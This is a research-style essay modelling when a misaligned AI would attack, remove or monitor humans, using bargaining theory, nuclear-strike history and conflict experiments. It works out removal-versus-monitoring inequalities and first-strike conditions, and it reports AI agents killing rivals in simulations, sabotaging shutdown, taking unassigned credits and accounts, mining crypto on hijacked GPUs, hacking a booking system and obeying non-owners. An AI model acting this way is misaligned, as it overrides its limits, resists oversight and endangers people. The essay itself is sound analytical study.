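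More generally, if the other side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the output, a very patient side will attack when

```
Δ(1 − d)  >  d
```

The rise has to be more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20%, and no rise is large enough if war would destroy half.

People could try to prevent war by giving the AI all 100 units this year. If the AI values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, getting 100 this year and 44 a year afterwards is worth about as much to it as 50 every year, which is less than the 56 it expects from war. But if the same shift in power took three years, people with enough savings to live on could hand over everything for those three years. The AI would accept, because that would be worth as much to it as 59 every year. Powell therefore stresses that a shift has to be rapid as well as large to cause a war. Patience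 also makes the AI more likely to choose war here, although in Thompson's model it gave an AI a reason to tax people instead of robbing them.

If people handed over their chips, their promise would be easier to believe, but they would also be weaker, and the AI could then demand more. Powell considers bargains like this, in which each concession affects who would win a later war. The weaker side keeps conceding without a war if each concession makes only a small difference to its chances of winning, but it may fight if a single concession would greatly reduce them. If war destroys 20% of the output, a concession would have to lower those chances by at least 25 percentage points to lead to war. Giving up every advanced chip at once might well lower people's chances by that much.

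### People's reasons to act first

The same reasoning applies to people who expect an AI to outgrow them. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this: AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden jumps worry him most because they leave no time for a series of small compromises. An AI that expected people to act on their fear of being outgrown might attack first.

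Some things the two sides might bargain over would themselves shift power. An AI would become weaker if it agreed to have an off switch, and people who let an AI improve itself would soon be weaker than the AI. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a little of it would shift power slightly. He suggests people could reduce the danger of war by capping how fast AIs improve.

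People might be able to attack the AI just by switching off a data centre. If that destroyed 5% of output, then under Powell's condition people would have reason to do it whenever the AI's chance of winning was about to rise by more than roughly 5 percentage points. They would have much less reason to act once hospitals, farms and power grids relied on the AI, because switching it off would then destroy far more. An AI that understood this would have a reason to make itself indispensable while it was still weak.

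These examples assume that everyone can see how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption and models states that have to estimate future shifts from past and present strength. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the earlier models predict. A government unsure whether an AI would keep improving might wait, which would be a mistake if the AI's next version could defeat it.

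### Removal compared with monitoring

A side can also prefer war when power is not shifting, because staying safe without fighting takes too many resources. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, who worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could become so expensive that the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than they together spend on defence each year. For example, losing 10% of their productive resources once is better than spending 15% on armies every year forever.

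An AI deciding what to do about people would face a similar comparison. It does better by removing them if

```
cost of removal + value of what people would have provided
    <  cost of monitoring + remaining risk
```

One risk of removing people as possible rivals is that the AI attacks and loses. If it succeeds, it gives up what people would have provided, including their work, anything it could learn from them, and any value it places on their survival. If it monitors people instead, the remaining risk is the probability that they still build a rival, multiplied by what the AI would lose if they did.

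As the power gap widens, an AI loses fewer resources by either removing people or monitoring them. Suppose that when the two sides are equally strong, the AI would lose 200 units of resources to monitoring and the remaining risk, and that this loss falls in proportion to the power gap. Suppose removal would use up 1,000 units at equal strength, but that this falls with the square of the gap, because a stronger AI loses less in a war and is less likely to be defeated. People are worth 5 units to the AI at every gap.

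| Power gap | Removal plus lost value | Monitoring plus remaining risk | The AI does better to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 200 | Monitor |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | Remove |
| 25 | 6.6 | 8 | Remove |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2 | Monitor |

With these numbers, people are in danger when the gap is between about 6 and 34. An AI below that range would risk too much by attacking, and one above it would gain more from keeping people than it would lose by guarding them.

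But this pattern depends heavily on the assumptions. If people are worth nothing to the AI, it removes them at any gap above 5, however strong it becomes. If they are worth more than 10 units, it never does. If their value starts at 100 units but shrinks as fast as the resources needed for monitoring, it has reason to remove them at every gap from 10 up. If removal takes only 100 units at first, and that amount falls no faster than the amount needed for monitoring, the AI has reason to attack even when the two sides are equally strong. If taking the chips halved both the resources needed for monitoring and the remaining risk, the AI in the table would never remove people, leaving aside the effort of taking the chips.

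So middling gaps are the most dangerous only if attacking is very risky for a weak AI and if a strong AI still values people at least slightly. The first condition seems likely. Soares and Christiano disagree about the second, which matters as much here as it did for sunlight.

Redwood Research's notes on deaths from takeover support part of the claim. They suggest that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be nearly certain of winning otherwise. An AI that had won only partial control might also improve its chances of keeping it by exterminating most people, but it might spare them for a while to keep human allies.

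### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice when a rival seemed to be building nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Some deliberations must still be secret, so they probably missed some cases in which a government decided against attacking.

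Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many of these decisions. President Kennedy considered using Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear programme, but the United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea before the two governments reached a deal. Most attacks that did happen were part of wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), summarising their findings in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel.

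States were more likely to attack a target if they had fought it before or if it was a dictatorship. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter states that thought the threat was serious enough, though it did influence some individual decisions, including American decisions about China and North Korea. An AI would have no past wars with people to make it suspicious, but it might remember many attempts to retrain it or shut it down.

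The attacks had mixed results.

| Target | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | 1942–44 | The first raid failed, and bombing in 1943 delayed production by a few months |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | 1981 | Israel destroyed the reactor, and Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| Sites across Iraq | 1991 | The United States badly damaged some, but many bombs missed and it did not know about other sites |
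| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2007 | Israel heavily damaged the reactor, and Syria bulldozed the remains |
| Enrichment plants, Iran | 2025 | Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged three plants, and inspectors lost access |

In its peacetime raids on Iraq and Syria, Israel had to destroy only one main facility each time, and neither country was close to having a bomb. Striking early made success easier but also meant attacking before anyone could be sure the threat was real.

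The raid on Osirak may have made the long-term danger worse. According to *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses Iraqi sources, Iraq had no secret weapons programme until Israel attacked. The programme it then began had to use a slower, more difficult method, but within a decade Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. An AI that destroyed one laboratory might likewise give people a reason to build a rival in secret.

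In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that an attack on Iran would work, since Iran had many nuclear sites, perhaps including secret ones, and its own experts could rebuild them. They also thought an attack was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. That was no longer true of Israel by 2025, because the two countries had exchanged strikes in 2024.

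*Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025 and the United States soon joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two governments said Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. But Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

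Until the attack, IAEA inspectors had access to every nuclear site Iran had declared. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. By June 2026, the agency had no information about the stockpile, according to *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (Associated Press, 2026). In November 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

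A second, longer bombing campaign began in 2026. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged but Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that Iran has since raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, roughly the level needed for weapons.

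The attackers greatly reduced Iran's known ability to enrich uranium, but they lost the inspections they had used to track how much uranium it had. In terms of the inequality, they took on the burden of removal and still had to monitor, now with less information and a more hostile opponent. An early AI that attacked people and failed to eliminate them could end up in the same position, though a superintelligence that could watch every building without anyone's permission would not.

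### What each side can see

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power happen because a state decides to invest in weapons. If its rivals can see that investment, they can threaten to attack before it pays off, so the state has no reason to begin and there is no war. If the state might be able to hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq in search of weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

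This suggests that people would be safer from an AI that feared rivals if it could easily see that they were not building one. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. A stolen copy of an existing model, or a method for training one with far fewer chips, would be much easier to hide. People may likewise be unable to tell whether an AI is secretly preparing to resist them.

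Visibility helps only if each side can stop what it sees the other doing, and if stopping it is easier than going to war. It also puts people at risk, because an AI that knew where every laboratory and data centre was would know exactly what to attack.

### Races among AIs

Competition among AIs could make people's resources valuable again. Christiano points out that growing a few days faster hardly affects how much a society of AIs can eventually obtain, but it could give one AI a much larger share, leaving less for the others. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

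Suppose two equally strong AIs are fighting over everything in reach. Under the contest formula used earlier, each can expect half. If one seizes people's factories and becomes 10% stronger, its share rises to 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%. That gain of 2.4% of everything is more than 20 million times Christiano's upper estimate of what an AI with no such rival would gain by killing people, which was one billionth. An AI fighting a rival also has fewer machines to spare for guarding people, who might help the other AI.

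If the second AI seizes as much from people as the first, each is back to half, but people have lost their factories. If seizing the factories took any effort, both AIs would do better by agreeing to leave people alone. But Redwood Research warns that AIs in an industrial race might fail to agree, and that any one of them that spared people could then lose a substantial share of its resources. Even an agreement might not help people. One commenter on Soares's post notes that several AIs could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

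Soares does not expect long fights of this kind because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race would end sooner, but the AIs would be in even more of a hurry during it.

### An AI that fears its own agents

An AI can also create its own rivals. One commenter on Soares's post argues that a superintelligence should worry more about the successors it builds than about anything people could build, because it is so much better than people at building AIs. Another replies that it could have to worry about both.

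The economist Joshua Gans modelled the first problem in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). His AI's only goal is to make paperclips. To gather many more resources, it would have to create an agent that specialises in gaining power. In his model, the more powerful can take whatever the less powerful hold. The AI would then have the same trouble controlling its agent that people have controlling the AI. If it cannot solve that problem, it does better to make paperclips with what it already has and never create the agent.

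As with attacking a city, an AI that already has a lot would accept less risk that an agent it creates will rebel. If a loyal agent would leave it with 100 units and a rebellious one with nothing, an AI with 10 units would accept up to a 90% chance of rebellion, and one with 90 units would accept no more than 10%. An AI might also avoid the problem by making exact copies of itself, or by learning how to give its agents its own goals. Gans's result applies only to some ways of building improved AIs, and a superintelligence might be able to use a different one.

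Even where the argument holds, it does not favour unclaimed matter. Machines sent to mine distant asteroids and copy themselves would be harder to supervise than machines on Earth. An AI that feared its own agents might therefore keep its industry small enough to control, or look for resources on Earth, where people already hold most of them.

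## Experiments and incidents in which people or AI agents could take or produce

In the contest models, each side works out which mix of producing and fighting would gain it the most, and chooses that mix. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play the models as games. AI agents have since faced similar choices, sometimes in experiments and sometimes in incidents where they acted in ways their developers had not foreseen.

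### People who could steal or produce

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people. Players met in pairs, and each divided a stock of resources between producing and fighting. Their output went into a common pot, which they split according to how much each had put into fighting. Both would have earned most if neither had fought, but the model predicts that both will fight.

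The players came much closer to this prediction than to full cooperation. They had become slightly more peaceful by the sixteenth round, and those who kept the same partner cooperated more than those who changed partners. When the experimenters made fighting more effective, players produced less. Under some of the rules, the poorer player in a pair narrowed the gap with the richer one, as Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts.

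*An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter, 1997) gave its two players different roles. The defender first divided resources between producing and guarding. The attacker saw this and then divided its own resources between producing and stealing. The model predicts that the attacker will steal nothing when attack is weak, put everything into stealing when attack is stronger, and put only part into stealing when attack is stronger still. The last prediction fits the earlier contest examples, in which a much stronger AI spent less on fighting. Over eight decision periods, the players' choices moved close to the predictions, mostly within the first few periods.

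In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (2003), Duffy and Kim had groups of ten students play a game for 30 rounds. In each round, a student chose either to steal or to produce, and producers also spent part of their time guarding. The instructions called the two roles Type A and Type B and did not mention theft. Duffy and Kim made stealing 3.4 times as effective as guarding.

In this game each thief earns θ/*D* times as much as each producer, where θ is 3.4 and *D* is the time producers spend guarding divided by the time they spend producing. If producers guard for 70% of their time, *D* is about 2.3, so a thief earns 46% more than a producer. The model predicts that the group will settle at this level of guarding, with seven thieves earning $0.60 a round and three producers earning $0.41. A thief who switched to producing would get $0.57. If nobody stole and nobody guarded,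 each student would earn $6.

In three other groups, an eleventh student chose what share of their time all the producers had to spend guarding, and earned the same as a producer. The model predicts that this student will choose 80%, at which point stealing pays less than producing, so everyone produces and earns $1.20.

| | Time spent guarding, predicted | In the last ten rounds | Thieves out of ten, predicted | In the last ten rounds |
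|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each producer decides | 70% | 56% | 7 | Slightly more than 7 |
| One student decides for all | 80% | 79% | 0 | 0.6 |

Producers who decided for themselves usually guarded too little, which encouraged more of the others to steal. In two rounds of one session, all ten students chose to steal, so there was nothing to take and nobody earned anything. The students who set the guarding time for everyone did much better, but all three tried lowering it to 70%, hoping that the others would keep producing. Between four and eight of the ten switched to stealing. By the game's formula, when producers guard for 70% of their time, a lone thief earns about $2.26 and a producer earns $1.80. At 80%, the thief earns $0.93 and a producer earns $1.20.

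We can use the same formula to work out how much people would have to guard against a stronger thief. Stealing stops being worthwhile when *D* exceeds θ. If the thief could earn ten times a producer's income from another source, *D* only has to exceed a tenth of θ.

| Effectiveness of stealing (θ) | Guarding time needed, thief has no better source | Thief could earn ten times as much elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
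| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 3.4 | 77% | 25% |
| 25 | 96% | 71% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% |

People facing an AI a hundred times as effective as their guards would have almost no time left to produce anything, unless the AI's asteroid mine was also extremely productive. The students had no such mine, and anything they produced could be stolen. The experiment therefore tests whether people respond to the rewards for stealing, but not whether they would leave others alone if they had unclaimed resources to use instead.

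In *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?* (Bruner and Oxoby, 2008), each player had ten laboratory dollars to keep, invest, spend on guarding the investment or spend on taking the other player's. The experiment varied whether investments grew by a factor of three or five, and whether a dollar of guarding was worth two or four dollars of attack. The model predicts that better guarding will raise investment from 60% of the money to 70%, and that the growth factor will make no difference. Players did attack less and invest more when guarding was more effective. Higher productivity did not reduce fighting, because it raised the value of the other player's investment as well as their own. Better mining machines would affect an AI's choice differently, because they would make an asteroid more productive without making a city any richer.

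Two other experiments changed what players could do about an attack. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that letting losers destroy resources after a defeat could reduce the effort players put into taking. When the same players met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting, often after a lot of early conflict. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), participants could form groups that pooled what they had, but this did not increase cooperation. The peace in Duffy and Kim's experiment depended on one person's power to make every producer guard, and people facing an AI might have no one with that power.

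### Agents that learned to fight over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested an early version of this choice with AI agents at DeepMind. In their game Gathering, two agents learned by trial and error to collect apples. Either could fire a beam that briefly removed the other from the game. Firing earned nothing directly, but it left the shooter alone with the apples. Agents seldom fired if they had trained with plenty of apples, but did so much more often if they had trained with few.

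Agents with larger neural networks also learned to fire more often. But in another game, Wolfpack, where hunters earned more by catching prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative. Greater ability seems to have made the agents better at whatever the game rewarded. They had not been trained on human writing, so they could not have been imitating stories about famine or war. However, the agents were equally strong, and an agent that was hit lost only some time, so the game resembles a scuffle more than a war.

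### Language models with nothing left to eat

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment with agents run by language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of creatures competing for sugar. The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, and their instructions contain no goal. Moving uses two units of energy, staying still uses one, and an agent that runs out dies. An agent gains 50 units from each energy source it reaches. Agents can also share energy, or kill another agent nearby and take its energy.

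In long runs with energy sources on the grid and up to 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked. GPT-4o attacked occasionally and shared a lot. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and none elsewhere. They repeated these trials after adding one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the added sentence | Trials with sharing, original wording |
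|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks. If so, the eight models attacked in 11 of 48 trials with the original wording and 4 of 48 with the extra sentence. Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both newer than GPT-4o, never attacked. All eight models date from May 2025 or earlier, so their exact rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

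The trials without energy sources also gave agents no unclaimed resources to use instead of taking from each other. An agent could attack, share what it had, or search for energy that wasn't there. Many pairs searched together until both died. The long runs are closer to the choice between taking a city's resources and using an asteroid's, and most of the aggression disappeared in those runs.

### Stories, prompts and free attacks

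Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing, which is full of people deciding how to stay alive. They may be right, but a model could also be continuing a story about desperate people without having any settled tendency to preserve itself. Before one attack, an agent sent its victim a message that could have come from a film: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

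The wording of the prompt may have encouraged this. Masumori and Ikegami told agents that they could "attack and kill" others, warned them that they would die without energy, and asked for their thoughts and feelings at every step. Milder phrases, such as "attack" alone, led to similar behaviour, so the word "kill" was probably not responsible. But the sentence about a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. It is equally plausible that the sentence made the model write a different kind of scene. Neutral labels such as Duffy and Kim's "Type A" would be a better test because they suggest no particular story.

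The rules also made fighting unrealistically easy, since they listed no energy use for an attack and agents had no way to defend themselves. An agent that cared only about energy would have had good reason to attack when energy was plentiful, because its victims would have held more of it. One agent in a long run held 343 units, nearly as much as seven energy sources. Extra energy is worth less to an agent that already has plenty, which may be part of why the models mostly left each other alone. Still, killing only when desperate looks more like human behaviour than like an effort to gather as much energy as possible.

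In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure from behind a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time despite the poison. Caution like GPT-4o's could make an AI less willing to start a dangerous war, but could also lead it to attack to avoid being shut down.

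In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents food and land and let them farm, trade or fight each day, with survival as their main motive. The agents began by robbing one another, then submitted to a single ruler and became peaceful. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people without a government would do the same. Because language models train on a lot of text about Hobbes, it is hard to tell whether the agents chose this solution because it worked or because they were repeating a familiar account of how societies begin.

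### Another team's credits

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tried to avoid these problems by giving agents ordinary office work. In one task, a cloud service is about to run over its budget. The agent can scale the service back and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline and can use either its own account or a more privileged one it was not assigned. Other tasks let an agent interfere with a planned shutdown. The prompts describe the work without mentioning the shortcut.

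Ten models each attempted seven tasks in eight versions, three times per version, for 1,680 runs in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. These rates include other shortcuts as well as taking resources, and the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions.

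Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. When the official route was open, agents completed the task in 98.9% of valid runs, so they had little to gain by breaking a rule. This open-route condition is the closest experimental parallel to an AI that can mine an asteroid. Agents mostly left other people's resources alone when they had another way to do the task, even though taking them would have been easy.

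But these agents wanted only enough to finish one task. An agent with 100 credits and a job that needed 80 had no use for another team's 50. The resource-seeking AI in the formal arguments always has a use for more, so finding a lawful source would not satisfy it in the same way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that the shortcuts they saw did not necessarily result from planning against human interests. They note that AIs sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates in some earlier tests, but that later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

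### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-known real case involves ROME, an experimental agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training to write and run code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how a security system flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected an outside attack or a badly configured system, but they traced the traffic to the agent by comparing the times of the alerts with their training records.

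ROME had diverted some graphics processors from its own training to cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money for computing work. Its instructions did not mention mining, and its tasks did not require it. The developers described such behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while it learned by trial and error. They concluded that current models were seriously lacking in safety, security and controllability. In response, they built training data and tests covering unsafe behaviour. They also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

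ROME's cryptocurrency mining resembles instrumental convergence, because money helps with many goals, but the money would have helped ROME only if it could keep and spend it. Mining also took computing power away from the training that was supposed to improve the agent. ROME may have been trying out actions at random, or reproducing something common in the code it had trained on. To show that it was seeking resources for a purpose, the developers would need evidence that it planned to use the proceeds, or that it mined more when money would have helped with its task.

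ROME also had to overcome very little resistance. It was already running code on the developers' machines, so it was more like an employee using the office computers for a private business. An agent doesn't have to be very capable to misuse what its developers have already given it, and ROME was a small model. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* gives its size as 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), with about 3 billion in use at any time.

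### A place in a fitness class

In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported that an Australian man's AI assistant hacked a booking system after he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. As in the office tasks, the agent could not complete its user's request in the ordinary way, and it didn't need to want anything for itself to act as it did.

Agents can also misuse resources because they obey the wrong person. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports on two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. The study's eleven cases include agents that followed orders from people who were not their owners. An agent that spends its owner's money because a stranger told it to has not shown any interest in resources.

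Axios reported in its article on ROME that an agent built by the engineer Dan Botero decided, without any prompting, to find a job. An agent that can earn money has an alternative to taking it, even though nearly everything an early AI could use already belongs to someone.

These incidents don't show how often AIs take things without permission, because no one knows how many agents had the same opportunities and left them alone. They are also only the cases that somebody noticed. ROME's developers learned of the mining because a firewall raised an alarm, and a much stronger system might have avoided setting it off. Such a system might also have left the processors alone because it expected its developers to notice, which from the outside would look the same as having no wish to take them. These agents also didn't have to risk much. An AI that attacked a city could lose its machines or its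 chance of ever reaching the asteroid, and ROME's decision to mine on processors it was already using is almost no evidence of whether it would take that risk.
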